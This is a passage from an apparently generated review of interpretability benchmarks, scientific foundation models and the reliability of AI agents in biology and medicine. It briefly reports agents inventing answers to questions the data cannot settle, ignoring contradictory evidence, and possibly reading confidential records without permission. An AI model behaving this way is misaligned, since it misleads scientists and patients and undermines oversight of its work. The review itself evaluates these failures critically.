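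The newer methods raise the opposite concern. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method can appear to find a variable that the model never computes. For example, if the activations contain the digits 7 and 5, a small network trained on them could compute the carry itself. The higher scores may therefore partly reflect the method's own calculations.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple baselines

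*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 500 concepts with two small Gemma-2 models. In the detection task, a method has to recognise text that expresses a concept. In the steering task, it has to make the model include the concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

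| Method | Detection (out of 1) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with a matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
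| Counting the words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

The probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering, so a direction that reveals a concept may be a poor way to control it. Counting words, which doesn't require looking inside the model, detected concepts nearly as well as the best methods. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a method has explained anything about the model.

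Choosing SAE features with labelled examples closed most of the gap in detection, which suggests that many of the original labels were poor. It did not help with steering, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later had more success in *Steering LLMs?*, where they matched features to the tags people put on their online forum posts, such as "baseball". Steering with the best matches worked about as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. They kept only the best matches, at most 50, so their result shows that some features work well, but an SAE may still lack a usable feature for the concept a scientist cares about.

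SAEBench covers more ways of judging an SAE. One of its measures has a language model predict from a feature's label which texts will activate it, and SAE features do better on this than neurons. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the measures and recommends abandoning two:

- Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for instance one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the features linked to gender.
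- Targeted probe perturbation switches off the features for one category, such as a profession, and checks that this harms only the probe for that category.

At some settings, both scores fell as the SAEs received more training. Chanin also used *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Chanin could therefore build an SAE that was perfect by design, but the bias-removal measure ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

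The other measures were more reliable, but most could not separate similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four variants three times each, only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven measured only how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations. A developer who ran such a comparison once could easily choose a variant that scored best by luck.

### Replacing learned parts with random ones

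Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores when it has hardly learned its features. They compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which some components were random. The best of these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing facts in RAVEL.

The RAVEL result is weaker evidence against trained SAEs than it seems, because it comes from a version in which the directions could move as long as their similarity to their random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction, so this version could learn a good deal. When the directions were completely fixed, the RAVEL score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The probing result is stronger evidence, because fixed random directions matched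 the trained SAE at one setting. With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, four types of SAE all reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. However, three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A scientist using an SAE like these could easily miss a rare feature, such as one for an unusual mutation.

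### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even a perfect score may not identify a unique explanation. For example, a network might output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Both procedures always give the same answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined tiny networks trained on this problem and found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each.

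The problem also occurs in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures that did the same job in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Which circuit a researcher reports may not matter much if they are interchangeable, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that reasonable changes to the analysis produced circuits that were not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative explanations were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low. Confidence may often be low on difficult scientific questions.

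SAEs have a similar problem. According to Chanin, earlier research found that only about 30% of features reappeared when researchers retrained the same SAE from a different random start.

A faithfulness score cannot always show which of two circuits is better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size that automated methods had found in language models. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched the full model's answers less often than the other circuit did. Most of these differences were small, with agreement lower by one or two percentage points on average, measured on only 100 test prompts. Geng and colleagues measured this agreement by replacing activations outside the circuit, so their standard for the better circuit is also imperfect.

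The errors were much larger when the evaluator replaced activations outside the circuit with zeros instead of activations from another prompt. For one InterpBench model, this test ranked the worse circuit higher in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. The higher-ranked circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. This is probably because a circuit's parts normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and zeros put them in conditions they never encounter. Geng and colleagues chose 100 misjudged pairs and restored some of the original signals, which corrected the ranking in 96.

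### How far the scores can be trusted

A good score on a patching test supports only the causal claim that, for inputs like those in the test, changing these activations changes the output as predicted. It does not rule out other explanations or show that the same mechanism operates on different inputs. Probing and labelling scores support even less, since they do not test whether the model uses the information. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assessed four families of methods, including probes and SAEs, on whether researchers can falsify their explanations, reproduce them and use them to make predictions. None clearly met all three standards.

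Applying these scores to a frontier scientific system would require a large extrapolation. The language models in MIB have between 117 million and 8 billion parameters, and the tasks involve names, two-digit sums and multiple-choice questions. The track for variables also excludes every example that the model gets wrong, although scientists would especially want to understand the errors. Researchers can patch the carry in a sum because people agree on how to add. No comparable algorithm exists for how an agent should weigh 20 experimental results before it identifies a gene as the cause, so researchers would not know which variables to look for. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

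Some researchers judge a method by its practical use. They consider it valuable if it detects a problem or controls a model better than the alternatives, even if its explanation is incomplete or one of several. AxBench takes this approach, and so far sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have performed poorly on it. Chanin cites a 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority after SAEs did poorly on practical tasks, including a probing task relevant to safety.

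Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting is better for controlling a model, but consider steering useful in research because it tests whether a feature's label is right. Prompting can change what a model writes without revealing how the model works.

Usefulness is also an easier standard for a laboratory to meet. A probe that reliably detected when an agent was answering from memory would be useful even if nobody could describe the circuit behind it. Its developers would have to test it on edited data, as Zhang and Li did with the swapped genes, and show that it catches cases a simpler check would miss.

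## Have models trained on scientific data learned mechanisms?

Developers usually train models of proteins and genomes to fill in missing data, such as a hidden amino acid or the next letter of a DNA sequence. A model can do this well by representing the mechanism that produced the data, or by learning patterns that hold only in similar data. To find out which, researchers check whether the model's activations encode parts of the mechanism and test whether the model can predict the results of interventions that were not in its training data.

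### Known biology in protein and genome models

*InterPLM* (2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract features from ESM-2, a protein language model trained on amino-acid sequences. Up to 2,548 features per layer correlated strongly with known biological concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs. These features covered up to 143 concepts, compared with 15 for individual neurons.

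Researchers can match a feature to a concept by comparing where the feature is active with the annotations in a protein database. Suppose a database marks 50 amino acids as zinc-binding, and a feature is active at 45 of them and at 5 others. Its precision and recall are both 90%, so "zinc-binding site" is a reasonable label. But some matches may occur by chance, as with Korznikov and colleagues' random SAEs.

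*InterPLM* also reports that researchers can use the features to steer which protein sequences the model generates. This is stronger evidence than a match because it shows that the features affect the output. However, a feature for a repeating pattern could make the model generate more repeats even if nothing in the model represents why the repeats make a protein strong.

Evo 2, the subject of *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), learned from 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. Its features include ones for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, the sites where regulatory proteins attach to DNA, and even structural elements of proteins, although the model reads only DNA. Goodfire, the interpretability company that trained the SAEs, reports in *interpreting evo 2* that many of the features matched known biological concepts in a large-scale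 comparison. Like the matches for ESM-2, these matches show only a correlation.

Evo 2 can also help identify disease-causing mutations, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026). A mutation is an intervention on the genome, but a model could predict that it is harmful without representing what the gene does. If almost every mammal has the same DNA letter at some position, natural selection has probably removed the alternatives. A model that has learned how rare those alternatives are could flag a change there as harmful.

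Some features might reveal new biology. *InterPLM* describes potentially new protein motifs, and Angela Andersen, in a review of the Evo 2 preprint, mentions unannotated patterns that may have a function. These are hypotheses until a laboratory alters the pattern in a real protein or genome and sees the predicted effect. InterPLM's features can also fill gaps in protein databases, but this is a smaller step because it means finding a familiar kind of site that nobody had recorded in that protein. The clear successes in both projects are recoveries of known biology, not experimentally confirmed new mechanisms.

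### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Nobody has a complete list of the mechanisms in a cell, but the law that governs a planet's orbit is well known. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tested whether a model that predicts orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. Their test had five steps:

1. They simulated millions of solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.
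2. They listed what Newton's laws need to predict the next position, namely the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Together, these are the system's state.
3. They created 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the state, and fine-tuned the model on them. A model that relied on the state would treat similar states alike. This one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.
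4. They fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on planets in our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training data. Its predictions of the forces were poor.
5. They fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. A program then searched for a formula that would reproduce the model's predictions from the two masses and the distance between them.

The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², so the force grows with both masses and falls with the square of the distance. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five left out the distance. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that received the true state, the program found the correct law every time.

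The comparison is not entirely fair, because the second model was given the masses. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around the same sun, so an orbit gives very little information about the planet's mass, yet the force is proportional to that mass. The missing masses could explain some of the errors across the 10,000 solar systems, but not why the formulas left out the distance, which the model could calculate from the positions. The exact formulas probably mean little, since the program will fit some formula even to erratic predictions.

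A model may learn only as much as its training task requires. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in models trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned the models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. Similarly, the orbit model could continue an orbit without using forces. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must learn a causal model to do well under every relevant change to its environment, but the orbit model's training did not require it to handle such changes.

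The failure also does not mean that neural networks cannot learn the law. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues that recovered it from a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the orbit model failed and which built-in assumptions would help.

### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Biologists can raise or lower the activity of one gene in living cells and measure how thousands of other genes respond. This experiment is called a perturbation, or in Pearl's terms, an intervention on the gene. Several large models trained on the gene activity of millions of cells can supposedly predict the results of such experiments.

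Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with much simpler methods in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They first used data from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half.

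The simple method adds the effects of the two single changes:

predicted change for A and B together = change for A + change for B

If raising gene A increases another gene's activity by 1.0 (on a logarithmic scale) and raising gene B increases it by 0.5, adding the two effects gives a predicted increase of 1.5 when both are raised. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this method, which uses no data on gene pairs.

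Adding the effects can't predict interactions, where two changes together have a larger or smaller effect than their sum. A model that had learned how genes regulate each other should be able to predict them. But none of the models was better at finding interactions than a method that always predicts no change from normal cells. That method finds some interactions because it always predicts less than the sum when both changes act in the same direction, and in most of the interactions in the data, the combined effect was smaller than the sum. The models rarely predicted effects larger than the sum, and correct predictions of them were rarer still. For most of the genes measured, three of the models (scGPT, UCE and scBERT) predicted the same value whichever genes had been perturbed.

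In a second test, the models had to predict the effects of perturbing single genes that were not perturbed in the training data. None consistently did better than a simple linear model or than predicting the average response to the training perturbations.

A linear model first trained on a separate set of perturbation experiments consistently did best. For two of the three datasets in this test, those experiments used another type of cell. Prior training on measurements of unaltered cells helped only slightly more than random numbers. This fits the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that such data generally do not determine the effects of interventions. But the models could also have failed for other reasons, such as poor design or too little fine-tuning.

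Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code, which makes a simple mistake in running the models less likely. They used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and newer models have since appeared. Other researchers have obtained similar results, though. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) lists several benchmarks in which single-cell foundation models did not reliably beat simple methods.

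### How an average can score well

Many perturbations trigger a common response. Damaging almost any essential gene may stress a cell and slow its growth, for example, so a model can make good predictions without knowing what a particular gene does. In this invented example, a method predicts the effect of reducing gene C by averaging the responses to reducing A and B:

| Gene measured | Reduce A (training) | Reduce B (training) | Average | Reduce C (test) |
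|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress gene | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Growth gene | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Gene X | +1 | 0 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Gene Y | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |

The error is the square root of the summed squared differences. For the average, this is √(1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.58, compared with 3.0 for predicting no change. The average also has a correlation of 0.91 with the true response. But its prediction would be the same for any gene, and it is wrong about the direction of gene X's response, the only one specific to C.

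Suppose another model predicts +4, −4, −1 and 0. It is exactly right about genes X and Y but predicts twice the true stress and growth responses. It looks worse than the average when measured by error (2.83) but better when measured by correlation (0.99).

Real models show the same conflict. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested a model whose predictions were specific enough to identify the right perturbation with a score of 0.962 out of 1, but whose error across all genes was larger than the error from predicting the average. Which result matters more depends on whether a biologist wants to tell perturbations apart or know the exact activity of every gene.

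*Systema* found that averages performed about as well as established models on ten datasets. One remedy is to subtract the average training response before calculating the correlation. In the example, the average would then predict zero for every gene, so the common response would not raise its score. *scDFM* (2026), which presents a newer model, includes measures of this kind alongside the usual ones.

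*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* found that models often predicted gene activity accurately but failed to recover the perturbation's effect, especially when the effect was weak. If a perturbation changes the activity of only a few genes, a model can get nearly every gene right by describing an unaltered cell. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that the ranking of models on one common dataset depended strongly on the measure used.

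*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, notes that foundation models do better than simple methods on some measures in some recent benchmarks, and concludes that "the jury is still out". But simple methods have improved too. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* describes one that did at least as well as deep models on four datasets when predicting how a new group of cells would respond to a treatment already tested on other groups.

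### Two rounds of the Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual competition to predict the results of perturbations. In 2025, teams had to predict how human embryonic stem cells would respond when particular genes were made less active. They received data on other perturbations in the same cells.

Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three measures of the models' predictions. The first checked whether each prediction was closer to the correct response than to the responses to other perturbations, the second checked whether the model had identified which genes would change, and the third was the average error across all genes. Almost every model did worse than the baseline on average error, but the rules did not penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures.

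Teams could also raise their scores on the first measure by exaggerating the size of every predicted change. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that random data could outscore the best models after a suitable transformation. A team from the company Turbine briefly led with a type of regression model first described in 1970 before finishing 15th, as it recounts in *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025).

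Arc Institute concluded that models did not yet consistently beat simple baselines on all measures, although they had improved at distinguishing perturbations and identifying affected genes. The winning team combined deep learning with ordinary statistics, giving its model each gene's average activity and how often that gene had responded in the training data. These statistics contain much of the information that makes an average a strong baseline.

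The 2026 competition was closer to a test of unseen interventions. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to predict responses in cell lines after receiving only measurements of unaltered cells from those lines. They could train on any other data they had. Six scoring measures replaced the previous three.

The final test covered 300 genes in three cell lines. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that public experiments had already tested 277 of these genes in one other cell line and 298 in two more. So the difficulty was predicting how the response would differ in an unfamiliar cell.

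The top five teams all started from real perturbation experiments in other cells and adjusted the results. Even the third-placed team, from Xaira Therapeutics, combined its large foundation model with existing experiments. Illumina (2026) won using its Billion Cell Atlas, a large collection of perturbation data. It scored 0.440, well ahead of FlowState's 0.335. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, used 222 public datasets and no pretrained foundation model. Its result suggests that a team can do well without private data or a very large model, but we can't tell from the competition how much of Illumina's lead came from its data and how much from its methods.

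Reusing earlier experiments is a sensible way to predict a response because many genes have similar effects in different cells. A model that had learned the mechanism should also predict where cells differ, but the leading models did this poorly. DeepTech深科技 describes the Arc Institute's analysis of the ten best models in the validation round. When the same gene was reduced in different cell lines, the predicted responses had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with only 0.55 for the measured responses. David Burke, one of the institute's AI advisers, said the models did not yet add much information to a measurement from another cell line.

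The models also predicted too many changes. A typical perturbation in the validation round significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, whereas Illumina's winning model predicted about 500. A biologist who chose genes for further experiments from such a list would mostly follow false leads. In the final test, scores were lower for U-87MG, a brain-cancer cell line in which a typical perturbation changed 102 genes, than for the other two lines, in which it changed 25 and 32.

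## What would unsupervised use in high-stakes science require?

A biologist who follows false leads from a gene-activity model loses time and money, but the experiments eventually expose the mistake. The risk is greater without such experiments. Unsupervised use in high-stakes science means acting on a system's result in medicine, drug development or safety when no qualified person has checked it. Examples would be a hospital giving patients whatever treatment an agent recommended, or a company raising the dose in a trial because an agent found no problem in the safety data. Trying an AI-suggested drug on cells in a dish doesn't count, because it would go through more tests before any patient could receive it.

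### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose an analysis takes twenty steps, from selecting the records to interpreting the estimate, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all twenty right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. Similarly, an agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has only about a 33% chance of succeeding in all of five independent attempts (pass^5).

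Real errors are rarely independent. If an agent misunderstands the question in 5% of projects and gets every step wrong in those, but makes no mistakes in the rest, its steps and its whole analyses are both right 95% of the time. If it instead makes exactly one error in every 20-step project, its step accuracy is still 95%, but no analysis is flawless. So a step accuracy of 95% is compatible with any overall success rate from 0% to 95%. Some errors also do no harm, such as a badly labelled chart that nobody uses, so a developer has to measure the success of whole projects instead of calculating it from the steps.

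Checking can stop errors from accumulating. The table shows what happens to the twenty-step analysis if a check after each step catches some of the errors and the agent then corrects them:

| Errors caught and corrected | Errors left at each step | All twenty steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| 20% | 4% | 44% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 99% |

The benefit of a checker depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the agent. Software that compares a number with a log, or a proof checker such as Lean, does not share a language model's mistakes. A second copy of the same model may share most of them and do little better than the 20% row.

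### Repeatability, confidence and abstention

An average score of 80% can describe two different systems. One solves each problem in four out of five attempts, which gives it a pass^5 of 33%. The other solves the same 80% of problems every time and never solves the rest, so its pass^5 is 80%. Running the first system several times would reveal its mistakes, because its answers would differ. The second could give the same wrong answer every time, so repeatability is necessary but does not show that an answer is right.

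Both patterns appear in BioMysteryBench, a problem set Anthropic introduced in *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench*. According to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Releases BioMysteryBench To Evaluate AI Capabilities In Bioinformatics Research*, on most problems that human experts could solve, the top models succeeded either in all five attempts or in none. On problems the experts found difficult, a much larger share of the correct answers came from problems that a model solved only once or twice in five attempts. A laboratory that ran a model once on such a problem and got the right answer would have been lucky. Laboratories would also most want help with these difficult problems, and would have the most trouble recognising a wrong answer to them.

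If a system can't always be right, its users need to know when to act on its answers. A calibrated system's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as acting on a right one does good. Acting is then worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 90%. If a system's "95%" answers are right 95% of the time, acting on 100 of them brings 95 units of benefit and 45 of harm. If they are right only 80% of the time, acting on them brings 80 units of benefit and 180 of harm, and a hospital that trusted the stated confidence would do more damage than one that ignored the system.

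In Leban and colleagues' tests, agents gave confidence intervals that were too narrow, which suggests that current agents are not calibrated well enough for unsupervised use in high-stakes science. Wider intervals would have corrected many of the misses, but they would not fix the more serious problem that some agents often answered questions the data could not settle. In high-stakes use, an invented answer to such a question could be worse than a slightly inaccurate answer to an ordinary one, because nothing in the data supports it. A system could avoid all errors by declining every question, but it would then be useless, so a fair test has to report both how often a system answers and how often those answers are right.

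Good calibration on one set of problems may not carry over to others. Claude Opus 5.5 did far better on ACED's well-defined causal questions than on its repair tasks, so a hospital that had tested the model only on the causal questions would have badly overestimated its reliability on repairs. An unsupervised system would also have to recognise when a case differs from the ones it was tested on.

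The system would also have to detect its own errors, including those that don't produce an error message. Anthropic describes several such errors in work with viral genomes. An agent can accidentally mix records from two public databases, GenBank and RefSeq, treat a partial genome as a complete one, or miss relevant records because the labels are inconsistent. In each case, the later code may still run without errors and produce a plausible result from the wrong data.

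### Confirmation in the laboratory

The case for trusting these systems despite such weaknesses is that some of their results work. In May 2026, Gottweis and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, described a Google system in the journal Nature. Its agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them against each other, and researchers then decide which ones to test. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* summarises the three biomedical tests:

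- The system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them selectively killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory at doses that patients could receive.
- It proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, which researchers confirmed in organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from human cells.
- It proposed a mechanism by which bacteria exchange genes, which a team at Imperial College had already discovered but not yet published.

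The last result is good evidence that the system did more than copy a published conclusion, although earlier papers could have contained parts of the answer. The other two show that its suggestions can hold up in experiments. Neither shows that a drug would help a patient, since many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in people. *Nature* published a paper on a second system, Robin, on the same day, and Nature Asia (2026) notes that the treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Both teams also designed their systems to work with a scientist involved, and Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) presents Co-Scientist as a partner for researchers.

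Protein design shows why a laboratory can use an unreliable system safely. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports on binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that two outside companies made and tested the designs, and that some of the best attached several times more tightly than any published before. Anthropic puts the typical success rate in the field at 10 to 15%. At a 10% success rate, a laboratory that tests 30 designs has a 96% chance of finding at least one that works, if the attempts are independent. The laboratory can then discard the failures, whereas someone who picked one design without testing it would have a 90% chance of picking a failure.

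Such tests cost almost nothing when the candidate solution is in mathematics or program search, but each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, according to *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists several AI findings that laboratories have confirmed, but describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) warns that a flood of AI-generated hypotheses could slow science down if researchers cannot reliably check them at the same scale. Researchers who receive suggestions faster will also be more tempted to act on some of them unchecked.

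### Microsoft's diagnostic study

The strongest recent results from medicine come from a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates a simulated panel of medical experts. It starts with little information, decides what to ask the patient, orders tests, and updates its hypotheses as the results arrive.

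WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of more than 300 very difficult cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47% for physicians. The system's investigations also cost less.

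An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used on its own, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, which also ran on o3, considered poisons that a patient could find in a hospital and asked about sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed this, and the total cost was $795.

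Across all the cases in that version, o3 alone was right in 78.6% and the standard MAI-DxO in 81.9%, so most of the accuracy came from the model. The panel mainly saved money, reducing the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735. Memorisation probably does not explain the results, because the system did about as well on 56 recent held-out cases, most of them published after the model's training data ended.

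The comparison with physicians is less informative. The cases came from the New England Journal of Medicine, which selects them partly because they are hard. In an ordinary hospital, a general physician would refer many of them to a specialist, but the physicians in the study worked without specialist colleagues. The patients were also simulated, and in the 2025 version the software invented plausible results for any test missing from the original record.

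None of the patients in the 2025 version was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who did not have one. This error rate matters a great deal in routine care. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a serious disease, and a system detects 9 of them but also wrongly diagnoses 5% of the others. It would diagnose about 59 people, of whom only 9 would have the disease. The later emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and Microsoft plans to test the system next on patients in the emergency waiting room at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

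Other studies also favour the models on final diagnoses. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes one in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) summarises a JAMA Network Open study in which models did well on the final diagnosis but worse on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Doctors use this list to choose the next test and to avoid missing something dangerous, so a high score for the final diagnosis can hide a weakness that matters in treating patients.

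MAI-DxO may still need supervision even if it is more accurate than a physician working alone. An error rate of 17% on 300 difficult cases means about 50 wrong diagnoses. A hospital would need to compare the system by itself with the system checked by a physician. Supervision would be worthwhile if the errors the physician caught outnumbered the correct diagnoses they overruled, after weighting each kind of mistake by the harm it does.

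### A disputed finding in molecular biology

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its new molecular-biology laboratory had made its first discovery. According to MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), Claude agents at the laboratory read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test what the agents report. In this case, 950 agents searched for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described the pattern before, and compared it to the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technology.

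Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". One argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised a different objection. He said his team had found the pattern first. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that his earlier description was in unpublished doctoral work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had also been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Anthropic denies this and that Mestre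 has stopped using Claude.

The dispute has little bearing on whether the pattern exists. If Mestre's team found it independently, it is more likely to be real. The dispute matters much more for judging the system. If the agents found the pattern without help, they might find others, but if information from Mestre's work had reached them, the result would be weak evidence that they can. The public cannot inspect the conversations or the training data to find out which happened.

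Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a discovery. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject the view that a discoverer must have capacities such as understanding or awareness of its own reasoning. They argue that discovery depends on successfully dealing with a gap in knowledge, which an AI system could do. Their argument concerns who deserves credit, but a doctor deciding whether to rely on a finding needs to know whether the evidence for it is good enough.

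### Whether a good result can justify a poor process

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way their agents work cannot justify the knowledge the agents produce, because the agents left evidence unused and claims untested. If an agent submits the right molecule after ignoring a contradictory spectrum, a chemist has no reason to believe the answer until someone checks it another way.

Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. They prescribe such drugs because trials have shown that patients benefit. A trial justifies using a drug even if the chemist who first suggested it reasoned badly. By the same argument, an AI-suggested drug that passes a proper trial is as well supported as any other.

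The reply is convincing for tested results, but unsupervised use means relying on untested ones. Every lithium tablet contains the same substance, so a trial on some patients helps predict how the next one will respond. An agent produces a new answer to each question, so its past record helps predict its accuracy only if the new questions are similar and it handles them in the same way. In the swapped-gene experiment, agents with a perfect record on the original data often gave the wrong answer once the data changed.

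A long enough record could still justify trusting a system with a narrow task. A hospital would need about 300 consecutive cases without an error to be 95% sure that the system's error rate is below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate has only a 5% chance of getting through that many. It would need about 3,000 to be equally sure that the rate is below 0.1%. The cases would have to be representative of those the system will be used on, and an update to the model could make the record obsolete. Evidence about how a system reaches its answers helps most where such a record is impossible, as with rare diseases or new kinds of experiment, because it can indicate whether the system would handle unfamiliar cases correctly.

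### What scientists want to control

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, interviewed 17 scientists about the tasks they would give to agents for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). Many would happily delegate processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and administrative work. The scientists wanted to be able to check which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the method they asked for, and which files it had opened. In a laboratory, they would need to know that it stays within limits on temperature and toxic materials.

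Ai2 groups the interviewed scientists' concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Only some of these depend on whether the answer is right. A correct analysis may still be unusable if the agent read confidential patient records without permission or if nobody can find out how it reached the result. Some scientists also worried about losing expertise, and one early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. The interviews covered only 17 people from an existing network, so they show what concerns scientists have but not how common each one is.

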